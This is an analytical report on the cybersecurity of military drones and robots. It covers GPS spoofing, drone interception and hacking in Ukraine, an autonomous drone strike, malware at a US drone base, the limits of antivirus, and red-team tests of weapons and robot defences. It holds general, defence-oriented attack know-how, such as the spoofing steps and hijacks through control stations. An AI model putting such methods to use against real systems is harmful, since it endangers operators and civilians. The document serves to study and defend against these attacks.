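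1. The spoofer's equipment receives the real satellite signals and calculates what the drone's receiver must be picking up.
2. It transmits copies that line up with the real signals at the drone, at first too weakly to have any effect.
3. It raises the power until the copies are slightly stronger than the originals. The receiver starts to follow the copies, but still computes the correct position.
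4. It gradually shifts the timing. The computed position drifts away from the true one, and the autopilot flies the drone in the opposite direction to correct an error that does not exist.

On 19 June 2012 the team tried this at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The target was the university's own Hornet Mini, an $80,000 uncrewed helicopter of a type used by police. It hovered about 18 metres up, 620 metres from the transmitter. The false signals indicated that the helicopter was rising, so the autopilot brought it down. A safety pilot took over just before it would have hit the ground. The transmitter cost around $1,000, but the software had taken four years to develop, according to WIRED's *Drone Hijacking?* (2012).

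The experiment was much easier than what Iran said it had done. The Texas team knew where the drone was and what its operator had told it to do, and the drone was hovering and using civilian GPS. Even then, the team claimed only short-term control. Once a spoofer has captured the receiver, the autopilot can no longer correct its own mistakes, so the attacker has to steer. That requires knowing the drone's true position to within metres, in real time, and predicting how the autopilot will react. Shepard and colleagues concluded that fine control is certainly difficult, though crashing a drone this way is not. Iran would have needed fine control to land a stealth aircraft almost undamaged.

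### Checking a position by other means

Spoofed GPS signals brought down the Hornet Mini even though it had an altimeter, which measures height without GPS. Its software combined the altimeter's reading with a prediction based on the vertical speed reported by GPS, so a false GPS speed made the combined estimate partly false. The altimeter would have been more useful as a check on GPS. If GPS reports a steady climb but the air pressure is not falling, the software could reject the GPS reading and switch to another way of flying.

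Motion sensors offer another check, because a drone can estimate its position from its own accelerations and turns, without an outside signal that an attacker could fake. But small errors accumulate. If an accelerometer is wrong by a constant *a*, the position error after time *t* is ½*at*². An error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, puts the estimate off by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. A sudden jump in a spoofed position would stand out, but a patient attacker could shift the position slowly enough to stay within the expected error.

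A drone with a camera and a stored map can detect the slow version of the attack, because landmarks do not move. It compares the ground below with its stored images and calculates its position. Better image recognition should help, since the software has to match the landscape in poor light, after snowfall or after weeks of shelling. Over open water or in thick fog, even excellent software may have nothing to match.

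A receiver with several antennas can detect spoofing because a spoofer's signals usually come from one place on the ground, while real satellites are spread across the sky. Checking for unusually strong signals catches crude attacks, but usually misses copies only slightly stronger than the originals. Satellite operators can also add a cryptographic signature that a spoofer cannot forge, although an attacker might still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay. In *Taking It to the House*, his testimony to Congress, Humphreys (2012) asked for such a signature on civilian GPS. He warned that no defence was foolproof, but said that affordable ones would make spoofing much harder.

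### Reports from the war in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine attack each other's drones every day, and both have reasons to exaggerate their successes and stay silent about their losses. The table sorts four reports by what the attackers achieved and how much of the evidence is independent of the claimant.

| Report | Outcome | Who makes the claim | Support from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers follow Russian drone operators, mid-2025 to February 2026 | Watched | InformNapalm, a group that took part | Matching serial numbers on wreckage |
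| Pocket receivers show Russian drone video, November 2026 | Watched | The manufacturers | Ukrainian interviewees describe the same method |
| Russia diverts Ukrainian drones into the Baltic states, May 2026 | Misdirected, perhaps on purpose | Lithuania's foreign minister | Drones did cross the border; cause and intent remain unproven |
| Hackers shut down servers behind Russia's modified drone software | Disabled | Ukrainian military intelligence | None in the published account |

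None of these reports describes a takeover.

The Ukrainian hacker group Fenix, working with the volunteer intelligence organisation InformNapalm, broke into the accounts of dozens of Russian military personnel and reached the monitoring systems of the crews that fly attack drones. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia used Belarus’s cell towers to bomb Ukrainian power plants* (2026), the hackers watched flight paths, missions and internal chats around the clock and passed the information to Ukraine's forces, but could not control the drones. Militarnyi's *InformNapalm* (2026) also says they could not control the drones, and adds that the information helped Ukraine shoot drones down. Both articles rely on InformNapalm's own account.

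Some physical evidence supports the group's claim. The group said that the Russian software and chats contained data on a series of drones whose serial numbers begin with the Cyrillic letters ЫЫ, and decoy drones with such numbers turned up in Poland and Latvia. This evidence makes the access believable but doesn't show how many interceptions resulted. Neither article explains why the hackers got no further. Perhaps the monitoring system only displayed information and the crews sent commands through a separate system, which would have prevented a serious leak from becoming a takeover.

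Ukrainian companies also sell receivers that show a Russian drone's video to the soldiers it is targeting. The Kyiv start-up CODE380 described its receiver in Livingstone's *Tiny Ukrainian receiver intercepts Russian drone feeds in real time* (2026). It weighs about 290 grams and picks up analogue video from up to 10 kilometres away, according to Internetua's *Російські "Молнії" більше не сховаються* (2026). *Ukraine’s New Drone Scanner Lets Operators Watch Russian FPV Video Feeds*, from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, presents a larger scanner that has a claimed range of 30 kilometres and also passes data to jamming systems. There is little doubt about the method. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, Molloy (2026) quotes one of 38 interviewees, who explained that a soldier need only tune a portable receiver to the drone's frequency.

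This is essentially the Predator problem 17 years later, though it may be a sensible trade-off on cheap drones, because a drone that explodes minutes after launch carries little information worth protecting. The weakness may not last, since digital video that hops between frequencies is much harder to intercept. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's president, has warned that a switch to digital could leave such receivers unable to pick up the video. He also warned that trusting a detector too much can be fatal, according to Internetua's *Новий кишеньковий гаджет України спрямовує камери російських дронів проти них самих* (2026).

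It is harder to judge whether drones were diverted deliberately. In May 2026, drones that crossed the border from Russia exploded at an oil storage site in Latvia, and the political fallout brought down the country's government. Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, accused Russia of "deliberately" redirecting Ukrainian drones with electronic interference. The Independent's *How Ukraine and Russia's drone war spread into Europe* (2026) used the word "hijacks" in its headline, but the experts it interviewed were more cautious. Christina Hayward of the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, thought Russian electronic warfare might have pushed the drones off course, either accidentally or deliberately. Mykola Bielieskov, a Ukrainian analyst, pointed out that Ukraine does not protect all its drones equally, and that decoys can be easier to spoof.

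Jamming alone could explain a drone that wanders across a border after losing its satellite position. Steering it to a chosen country would take spoofing, though not the fine control needed to land it. Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed instead that Ukraine was preparing to launch attacks from Baltic territory, but The Independent called this unsubstantiated. Both sides know that a drone's path alone rarely proves intent. When at least 19 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, Russia said it was an accident, but InformNapalm says the hacked chats show that the flight was a deliberate test of Belarusian mobile phone masts as a datalink.

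Ukraine's military intelligence service, HUR, says its hackers disabled the servers behind the modified software that Russian forces use on civilian drones made by the Chinese company DJI. According to Kyiv Post, Russian crews then lost their friend-or-foe identification system and could no longer stream video to command posts or fly the drones from a computer. The article says both that the Russians lost access to their drones and that they had to resort to manual control, so the extent of the disruption is unclear. If the claim is true, the hackers disabled part of a fleet through its software supplier, without hacking the individual drones.

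### Replies to jamming: antennas and cable

Jamming remains the routine attack, and drone makers counter it in several ways, including changing frequencies. In 2023 attack drones mostly used two radio bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. Molloy reports that they have since spread across roughly 300 to 1,200 megahertz, a range that jammers along the front cannot fully cover.

A better antenna can also make a drone harder to jam without making it more intelligent. Russia has fitted its Shahed long-range attack drones with bigger antennas, and Ukraine now needs about twice as many jammers to stop each upgraded drone, according to Livingstone's *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming* (2026). Antennas of this general kind combine signals from several elements to cancel noise from particular directions. In theory, *n* elements can cancel up to *n* − 1 jammers in different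 directions. Going from 8 elements to 16 would raise that limit from 7 to 15, which would fit the reported doubling.

Fibre-optic control goes further by replacing the radio link with a glass thread, about as thick as a hair, that the drone unwinds in flight. An enemy has no radio signal to jam or intercept, and would need access to the cable or the equipment at either end to forge a command. The pilot can also steer by the camera picture, so false satellite signals have little effect.

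Ukraine's National Guard has quickly adopted fibre-optic drones, which now make up 70% of the drones it uses, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*). The figure does not cover Ukraine's other forces.

One limit of fibre-optic drones is their range. A Ukrainian manufacturer claims up to 25 kilometres for its new models, according to 24 Канал's *Нові FPV-дрони "Української бронетехніки" дістають ворона на відстані до 25 кілометрів* (2026). Safronov (2026), in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, found reels four times that length on sale in Russia, but their sale does not show that a drone has flown that far. Longer cable is heavier and has more chances to snag or break. Fibre also does not protect the control station from malware, which has infected control stations at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada.

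### Autonomy and the Zaporizhzhia strike

The remaining answer is to let software on the drone do the pilot's work. Armies already do this widely for the last part of an attack. A person chooses the target and the software keeps the drone pointed at it, so jamming in the final seconds no longer matters. A fully autonomous drone would not need a link at any point in the flight.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Ukrainian investigators concluded that no person was steering the drone, a cheap fixed-wing model called the Molniya. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called it the first documented case in which a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killed civilians,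 as The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports.

According to the investigators' account, which the New York Times published and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises, Russian operators programmed the drone to fly towards the petrol station. It carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small civilian computer that costs a few hundred dollars, with stored images of the terrain that could keep it on course. Near the station, they said, software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks selected the final target. The drone then failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

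A remote pilot is very unlikely, because the drones had no antennas for communicating with an operator and none of the group of about six was transmitting. It is less certain that the software was searching for propane tanks, since that claim depends on code that Ukrainian officials say they examined. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026). Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to the article.

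The design worked as a defence against radio attack because Ukraine had no datalink to jam, no video to intercept and no commands to forge. Satellite spoofing would also have been little use if the drone was navigating by its terrain images. An opponent would instead have to block or fool the camera, perhaps with smoke, covers over real tanks or convincing decoys, or tamper with the drone's software before launch.

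The Russians had also left the drone's computer unencrypted, so investigators could read the code that listed the kinds of objects it would attack (Katola, 2026, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*). Knowing the list helps defenders decide what to hide. If they also recovered a working copy of the recognition software, they could test disguises against it as often as they liked without the Russians knowing. Encryption would slow them down, but the drone has to decrypt its software to run it, so a skilled investigator with an intact drone may still find a way to read it.

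The strike also shows why capability and robustness need separate tests. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone interfered with the drone. It missed because it could not get past a building, an ordinary flying failure. A more capable AI might have steered around the wall and hit the propane tanks, possibly killing more people, but it would not necessarily have been better at telling a real tank from a decoy.

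Without an antenna, the drone also had no way to receive an order to turn back. The Russians could not have called it off if civilians had gathered below, or if they had discovered a mistake in its programming. A link gives operators that choice, but it doesn't guarantee restraint, since these operators had sent the drone to a petrol station in the first place.

A designer could add a small receiver that accepts only an authenticated order to abort, but would then have to decide what the drone does when it receives no signal. If it aborts, the enemy can stop the attack by jamming, which is the weakness that autonomy was supposed to remove. If it continues, the jamming that usually surrounds a target may block the order to abort. The abort key would also be on board. If every drone had the same key, stored as openly as the software in Zaporizhzhia, anyone who recovered an unexploded drone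 could use the key to turn back the others.

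## Malware at a US drone base and what antivirus can do

A secure radio link does not protect a drone if malware infects the computers on the ground. In September 2011 the US Air Force found malware at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews remotely flew armed Predator and Reaper drones over Afghanistan and other countries. The malware does not seem to have affected any flight, and it probably wasn't written to target drones. But it got into a closed military network, and some of the people who dealt with it said it was hard to remove.

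### Two accounts of the infection

Wired magazine broke the story on 7 October, after three unnamed people confirmed the infection to its reporter, Noah Shachtman. "We keep wiping it off, and it keeps coming back," one of them said, according to the American public radio station KUNC (2011). This source thought the virus was harmless but wasn't sure. Four days later, Shachtman (2011) reported in *Get Hacked, Don't Tell* that the Air Force's network defenders had learned of the virus from his first article.

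The Air Force answered on 12 October with a statement, which Dark Reading's *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011) reproduces in full.

| Question | Press reports | Air Force statement |
|---|---|---|
| What did the malware do? | Recorded the pilots' keystrokes | Stole login details, but was not a keystroke recorder |
| Where was it? | In the drone "cockpits" | On a separate Windows network that supported missions, not in the flight controls |
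| Who found it? | Staff at Creech, who kept it to themselves | The network defenders of the 24th Air Force, who then told Creech |
| Did removal work? | It kept coming back | The Air Force had isolated it and begun to clean the computers |
| Did it do any harm? | No sign of any so far | None to flights; it was a "nuisance" |

The two accounts of who found the malware can't both be right, and nobody has published evidence that settles the matter. The Los Angeles Times' *Combat drones' computer systems reportedly infected with virus* (2011) noted that Wired relied on unnamed sources. But part of the official version also came from an unnamed source, a defence official who told the Associated Press that criminals normally used this malware to steal passwords from people who gamble or play games such as Mafia Wars online. The correction did not reach everyone in the Air Force. F. E. Warren Air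 Force Base's *Flash media possible cause of Predator Drone Virus* (2011) still described a keystroke recorder at the end of October.

The disagreement about where the malware was may be partly a matter of wording. The Associated Press reported that it had reached ground systems that run backup power, environmental controls and workstations. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Treating a Virus*, General Robert Kehler, head of US Strategic Command, referred to "support elements of a ground control station". A reporter could reasonably call some of that a cockpit. Whether the malware recorded keystrokes matters less than it might seem, because malware can capture passwords with or without doing so. But on a network without an outside connection, it would have had no easy way to send the passwords to anyone.

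Both sides agree that portable hard drives carried the infection. Crews used the drives to load map updates and move mission videos between computers, according to *US Air Force calls drone fleet virus a 'nuisance'* (2011), and drone units at other bases were under orders to stop using them. Kehler thought the malware had probably come in when somebody changed a drive by hand. The military had already suspended the use of memory sticks in 2008, after a worm called agent.btz spread through Defense Department computers, and in 2010 it allowed them again only for essential tasks.

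The drives could also explain why the malware kept returning, if staff cleaned a computer and then plugged an infected drive back into it. The computer scientist Fred Cohen described the general problem in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984). He warned that if a system keeps running while somebody disinfects it, the remaining copies of a virus can reinfect the clean programs, and the cleaning may never end. A base with drones in the air can't easily switch everything off at once to prevent this.

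### How antivirus recognises malware

The oldest antivirus method is to search for signatures, which are stretches of code or data known to occur in malware. The antivirus company studies a malicious program, adds its signature to a list and sends the list to customers. This works well against common malware. The Air Force said its standard tools had detected the program at Creech, which it described as a type "found routinely on computer networks".

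A signature scanner misses programs that aren't on its list of known malware. *Darwin Turing Dawkins* (2024) explains that some viruses change their own code as they spread, so a copy may no longer match. A hostile intelligence service can evade the scanner without self-changing code if it writes a program for one drone base and uses it nowhere else, because no antivirus company will have had a copy to study. For this reason, the US National Security Agency's leaflet *Application Whitelisting Trifold* calls blocking known malware a reactive technique.

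Behaviour rules detect malware by what a program does. An antivirus product might stop any program that suddenly encrypts hundreds of files, even if nobody has seen it before. But malware can do its work with ordinary functions. Cohen noted in 1984 that a virus uses the same computer services as legitimate programs. At Creech, copying mission video to a portable drive was part of the job, so if a spying program had done the same, its activity would have been hard to distinguish from the crew's.

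Machine-learned detection replaces the hand-written list with a statistical model that estimates how likely a new file is to be malicious. Engineers train the model on large collections of malicious and harmless files. It can catch variants of known malware that don't match an exact signature. But there are few examples of malware for military robots to train it on, and a determined attacker can buy the same product and keep changing a program in private until the product no longer flags it.

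All three methods may also miss attacks that use no malware, such as a login with a stolen password or the forged commands that the Vision 60 robot dog accepted.

### Why no detector can be perfect

Cohen proved in the 1980s that no detector, however intelligent, can catch every virus. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by inserting a copy of itself, sometimes altered, into their code.

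Suppose somebody has written a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D always finishes and correctly reports whether the program is a virus. Now imagine a program C that contains D and does the following:

1. Run D to check whether C is a virus.
2. If the result is "virus", do nothing.
3. If the result is "not a virus", infect another program.

If D reports "virus", C infects nothing, so C is not a virus and D is wrong. If D reports "not a virus", C infects another program, so C is a virus and D is wrong again. Therefore, a perfect D cannot exist. The argument assumes only that D is a program, so it applies to an AI model as much as to a simple scanner.

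Evans reaches the same conclusion in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* without using C, which may look like a trick. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Evans takes any program P and builds a new one that runs P and then infects a file. Evans redirects P's changes to temporary copies of the files so that P cannot infect anything itself, so the new program behaves as a virus only if P stops. A perfect virus detector could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

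Cohen also proved that no program can always tell whether one piece of code is an evolved version of another, a result that *Metamorphism* (2026) restates. This sets a theoretical limit on detecting viruses that rewrite themselves.

These proofs rule out only a detector that is right about every possible program. Evans stresses that a detector could still be right nearly all the time, and that its makers can choose which errors to accept. A detector that flags every program misses no virus but is useless, and one that flags nothing never raises a false alarm. Real products are somewhere in between. The proofs also assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. In principle one could test a program on a real machine by running it until the machine repeats an earlier state, but even 16 kilobytes of memory allow 2¹³¹⁰⁷² states, a number with more than 39,000 digits. (Evans gives it 81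 digits, which is a slip.)

Cohen also made an observation that is more practical for a robot's owner: somebody can build a detector for any particular virus, but somebody can also write a virus that escapes any particular detector. His example is a virus that marks infected files with the line 1234567. A scanner that looks for this line catches every copy until the attacker shortens the line to 123456. A more capable detector is harder to evade, but an attacker who has a copy of it can keep testing new viruses against it for as long as it takes.

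### Permitted programs

A permitted-program list, also called an allowlist or whitelist, avoids Cohen's problem. The owner lists the programs that may run, and the computer blocks all others (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015, *Guide to Application Whitelisting*). A typical system computes a fingerprint of each file, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and compares it with the approved fingerprints. This check always finishes because the computer doesn't have to work out what an unknown program would do.

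Such a list could have stopped the password stealer at Creech from running even if no antivirus company had ever seen it. The drawback is that somebody has to approve each new program. The guide therefore recommends the method mainly for computers whose users can't install software themselves, such as a public kiosk, according to Defense Daily. A robot is more like a kiosk than an office laptop, because it runs the same few programs every day and soldiers don't need to install personal software on it.

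A list of approved programs does not help if one of those programs is flawed. In the UniPwn attack, the Unitree robot's own software ran the attacker's commands. An approved program can also be malicious from the start. Developers often build robots from shared components for the Robot Operating System (ROS), the family of software that the Vision 60 also uses. *Risk Analysis and Policy Enforcement of Function Interactions in Robot Apps* (2021) found that the ROS platform did not inspect submitted code, and showed that an attacker could upload malicious components and compromise any robot application built on them. A manufacturer that approved such a component without reading its code would put the attacker's program on the list.

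These lists can include the fingerprint of the file that holds an image-recognition model, so the owner can detect whether somebody has replaced the model. More capable AI could make the lists harder to use. If the AI on board writes and runs new programs to solve problems as they arise, nobody can approve those programs in advance, so the owner must forbid this or confine the programs to an isolated part of the computer. Cohen's 1987 paper describes the same trade-off. A system whose programs nobody can alter is safe from infection, but it is no use to anyone who needs to create new ones.

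### Signed updates and secure start-up

The list has to change when the manufacturer repairs a flaw. With signed updates, the manufacturer signs the new software with a secret key, and the robot checks the signature with a matching public key. The public key can verify signatures but cannot create them, so an enemy who captures a robot and reads its memory still can't forge an update. The Unitree robots described earlier lacked this protection because they stored the keys needed to forge one.

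A valid signature does not prove that software is safe. An old version with known flaws still has a valid signature, so the robot should also refuse to install earlier versions. If attackers break into the manufacturer's systems and steal the secret key, or insert their code before the software is signed, every robot will accept the malicious software.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to distribute updates securely. Most of its obligations apply from 11 December 2027, according to *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026). The law exempts products made only for defence, but it covers civilian robots sold in the EU, which armies sometimes arm.

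Secure start-up also applies the check when the robot is switched on. A small program that nobody can alter, usually stored in the processor chip, verifies the signature of the next program before starting it. That program verifies the one after it, and so on up to the operating system and the robot's own software. If an intruder has replaced any of them, the robot does not start or loads a clean copy. This would counter the kind of permanent back door that forged firmware allows.

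However, secure start-up doesn't protect the robot once it is running. An intruder who exploits a memory error during a patrol can keep control until somebody restarts the robot, and can then exploit the same error again. Restarting before each mission at least forces the attacker to repeat the attack.

### Watching for abnormal behaviour

Some attacks get past all these checks because they use approved software, so the remaining option is to watch for unusual behaviour. An example design for factories from the US standards institute, NIST (2022), combines this monitoring with lists of permitted programs, checks for altered files, and user authentication.

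A robot should be easier to monitor than an office computer because its software does fewer things. If the program that controls the legs suddenly connects to an unknown server, something is wrong. The robot's physical behaviour is harder to judge. Soldiers may drive a robot in ways nobody tried in training, and a monitor trained on quiet patrols could mistake the robot's behaviour in its first battle for signs of hacking.

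Antivirus software has to share the robot's computer with the programs that keep it moving. Sabouri notes that a communication delay of 50 milliseconds, which would hardly affect a wheeled robot, can make a robot dog miss its footing on stairs. If the dog corrects its balance 1,000 times a second, each correction has to finish within one millisecond. A full disk scan at a bad moment could delay these corrections and make the robot fall. A manufacturer can restrict full scans to times when the robot is parked, but then they can't catch an intruder during a mission.

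Robots also spend long periods offline, when antivirus signatures go out of date. A list of permitted programs needs to change only when the software does. If antivirus detects an infection while the robot is offline, the alert may not reach anyone. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so it could not have reported an infection.

Office antivirus often quarantines a suspicious file it detects, moving it where it can't run. Lecture notes on industrial security from LMU (2026) warn against ever doing this automatically on industrial control systems. On a robot, a false alarm could quarantine the balance software and make the robot fall. Robots of the same model have the same files, so one mistaken signature could disable a whole fleet on the same day.

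A more careful design would alert the operator and lock the weapon but leave the robot able to move. An enemy could still disarm the robot by planting a harmless file that resembles malware. The designer has to decide whether it is worse for a robot to lose its weapon in a fight or to keep it while an intruder may be in control.

### Products for robots, and who tested them

The best-documented antivirus product for robots is the Robot Immune System (RIS), from the Spanish company Alias Robotics. It runs on the robot's controller and combines what the company calls a "next-gen antivirus" with repairs for known flaws, encryption and intrusion prevention. The EU is contributing about €2.5 million to a €3.57 million project to develop it, according to the European Innovation Council.

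Much of the published research on attacking robots comes from the same company. *Industrial robot ransomware* (2019) presented a prototype that locks a robot arm and encrypts its data, and announced RIS as future work. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a study of attacks on consumer robots, received money from the EU's RIS project. The company profits when customers worry about these flaws, though the flaws can still be real.

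RIS partly failed in its most informative test. Mayoral-Vilches, Pinzger and colleagues (2020), in *Can ROS be used securely in industry?*, built a simulated assembly line with six identical robot arms and tried to take it over. They hijacked two of the three arms whose controllers RIS protected by first taking over the arms' control stations. RIS let the commands through because they came from computers whose behaviour it had been trained to accept.

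The third protected arm resisted attack, while a similar arm without RIS was easily compromised. Both worked independently of the ROS network, so the comparison is fairly good, though it covers only one pair. The paper's summary table contradicts the text by listing the protected arm among those affected by one attack. Alias Robotics paid for part of the study and employed two of its five authors, so a result that exposes a weakness in its product is more believable than a favourable one. An enemy who captured an operator's tablet would have the same advantage as the researchers who took over the control stations.

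In the same year, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky (2020) said that its industrial product and RIS could together prevent attacks on networks with robots. Protecting the control stations as well is a sensible response to that weakness, but both companies had products to sell.

The newest version of RIS adds an AI that looks for intrusions and responds to them. Mayoral-Vilches, who works for Alias Robotics, reports that an attacking AI achieved 79% of its objectives against an unprotected Unitree G1 humanoid and 14% against one with RIS. On a robotic lawn mower, the share fell from 75% to 8%. The attacker did not gain root access or remote control of the humanoid while RIS was running. RIS inspected traffic in less than 100 microseconds, a tenth of the time available in each cycle of a 1,000-hertz control loop. Mayoral-Vilches also writes that the AI flagged the attack on the humanoid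 within eight seconds, but describes the paper's response timings as "illustrative".

These results don't show how much the AI contributed, because the tests compared unprotected robots with robots that had the AI as well as a firewall and other ordinary protections. Simple measures may account for much of the improvement. *Securing UAS Fleets from Cyber Attacks* (2024), from the American research organisation CNA, found that operators can fix many drone vulnerabilities just by changing settings.

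Alias Robotics supplied both the attacker and the defender in these tests. It has since announced trials on other machines, including robot dogs, but it ran those itself too, with its own laboratory as one of the three sites. No outside laboratory seems to have published a test of RIS. A convincing test would give an independent team a copy of RIS and several months to practise against it, since a determined attacker could probably get both.

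## US tests of weapon systems and the rules on access control

Independent teams attack American weapons to test their security, but usually for only days or weeks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied reports of such tests from 2012 to 2017 and published what it could without revealing secrets. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), nearly all the major weapons operationally tested in those years had flaws an enemy could have used to disrupt their missions.

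### How the testers got in

A red team is a team that attacks a system to test it. A two-person red team took an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to gain full control of it. One team took over the operators' terminals, so it could watch their screens and manipulate the system. Another made a message appear that told users to insert two quarters to continue.

Much of this took little skill. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons ran commercial or open-source software that still had its default passwords, which the testers looked up online. A Pentagon test official told GAO that the time it takes to break a password is a poor measure of security, because a determined adversary could spend months or years on a system and wouldn't care whether one step took hours or days. That is a fair objection, but it also means that a password that took a week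 to break would have been little more reassuring.

One weapon had role-based access control, which gives each user only the permissions their job requires. But messages inside the system were unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password and log in with them. Another weapon kept out remote attackers but not "near-siders", the Pentagon's term for people who have no account but can physically reach the machine. These might include a visitor touring a Navy ship, and for a ground robot they would include enemy soldiers who find it.

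Defenders often didn't notice the attacks. GAO gives no overall detection rate, but one team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed although it was deliberately "noisy". When a team rebooted one system to interrupt its mission, the operators didn't suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. One intrusion detector did recognise the testers' activity, but it was always showing red, so the operators had stopped taking its warnings seriously. In several tests, the logs recorded the attack but nobody read them. A capable AI could help by reading every line of a log, but the operators would ignore it too if it raised false alarms as often as that detector.

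Projects didn't always fix known flaws. One had corrected only 1 of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and the next team used the same flaws to take control. The officials in charge said they had identified a solution but had not put it in place because of contractor error.

### How officials replied

Many weapon project officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems nobody had tested. Officials at one agency could not point to test results and instead listed the security measures they had installed. Others called the tests unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. Test organisations and the National Security Agency rejected this, saying that real adversaries don't face the testers' limits on time and money, and that the extra information helps a short test imitate a long attack.

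The testers have the better argument, at least for robots that soldiers lose near the front, because an enemy who captures one can study it for as long as he likes. The tests were also less demanding than a real attack. One team had only 41 hours with a system, another could not attack the contractor's network, and most teams imitated attackers of low to moderate skill. However, these weapons were still in development, and engineers may have fixed the flaws before troops received them.

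GAO does not name the weapons, so nobody can tie its findings to a particular drone or robot. It studied major projects, generally those expected to cost more than $480 million for development or $2.79 billion for procurement, in 2014 dollars. A large armed drone could pass that threshold, but a robot dog with a rifle almost certainly would not. Small robots are simpler, which should make them easier to secure, but fewer professionals test them. Independent researchers found equally basic mistakes in robot dogs, including missing authentication.

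### Fewer people to oversee the tests

The Pentagon issued or updated at least 15 policies on weapon cybersecurity between 2014 and 2018. One of them required operational tests to treat cyber threats as rigorously as other threats. But the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees these tests, has since lost staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes a June 2026 GAO report, which found that cuts since May 2025 "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" the office can provide. This also weakens oversight of a faster purchasing route that bypasses the usual process, which the Pentagon may well use to buy robots. The office also had no permanent director in March 2026, when Carroll Quade signed DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) as the official performing the director's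 duties.

The remaining staff told GAO that they now cover more weapons, often outside their own field, and lack expertise in electronic warfare, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Electronic warfare includes jamming and spoofing, so this gap matters particularly for robots. GAO concluded that weapons are now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but it did not identify any that had.

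### Permission to move, aim and fire

A designer can separate driving from firing and also make aiming a third permission with its own key. The aiming permission needs careful design because the best camera is often on the gun mount, so a scout who only wants to look around may have to aim the weapon to do so.

The AI on board needs permissions too. Software that follows a route has to be able to move the robot, but if it has no firing key, an attacker who deceives or replaces it can't fire the gun through it. An army will be tempted to grant a more capable AI more permissions because it could do more with them, but each one also makes the AI more useful to an attacker who takes it over.

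The weapon could require two people to approve firing, so that one stolen tablet is not enough. This would make misuse harder, but it would also make legitimate use more difficult. The table uses invented numbers to compare three rules. It assumes that the enemy has a 5% chance of holding any one person's key, that each person is reachable 90% of the time, and that all these events are independent.

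| Who must approve a shot | Enemy holds enough keys | Owner can fire |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 5% | 90% |
| Both of two people | 0.25% | 81% |
| Any two of three people | 0.7% | 97% |

The figures in the last row come from 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, the chance that at least two of three independent events happen. Requiring approval from any two of three people is better than relying on a single approver on both measures. However, if all three people are in the same dugout, one raid could capture every key and one jammer could cut everyone off. Approval also takes time, and two people who look at the same falsified video may make the same mistake.

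### Keys that expire

If a key expires, a thief can use it only for a limited time. The weapon might accept firing orders for four hours, for example, and then require a renewal from headquarters. Shorter periods limit the damage from theft but need more renewals, any of which can fail. Suppose a mission lasts 12 hours and each renewal has a 2% chance of failing. Four-hour keys need two renewals, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. One-hour keys need 11 renewals, and the chance rises to about 20%. An enemy who knew the schedule could also jam the renewals to disarm the robot.

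The robot also needs a trustworthy clock. If it takes the time from GPS, an attacker who fakes the signal might make it accept an expired key or reject a valid one. An internal clock that nobody can turn back avoids this, and an error of a few seconds doesn't matter when keys last for hours.

A designer could make the firing permission expire but not the driving permission, so that a robot that misses a renewal can still drive back.

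### One robot, captured

A hypothetical unit has 40 armed ground robots. Their firing keys expire at 6:00 a.m., but their driving keys don't expire. At 5:00 a.m. one of the robots hits a mine and loses a track. Enemy soldiers reach it at 5:40, while its computer is still running.

The worst design would give all 40 robots the same keys and store them in readable form. The enemy could copy the keys from one robot and send forged commands to the other 39. The expiry time would limit forged firing orders to 20 minutes, but the enemy could keep driving the robots away until the unit changed the driving key in every one. Sending the new key by radio, encrypted with the old one, wouldn't help because the enemy could decrypt that message too.

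If each robot had its own keys, the stolen keys would work only on the captured robot. The robot could also check its operator's orders with a public key, as with signed updates, so it would carry no key that the enemy could use to forge orders. It would still need a secret to prove its identity to the control station. The enemy could use that secret to pose as the robot and send the crew false video, or to look for a flaw in the station. The crew should therefore cancel the robot's credentials before 5:40, which means accepting that the robot is lost when they may still hope to recover it.

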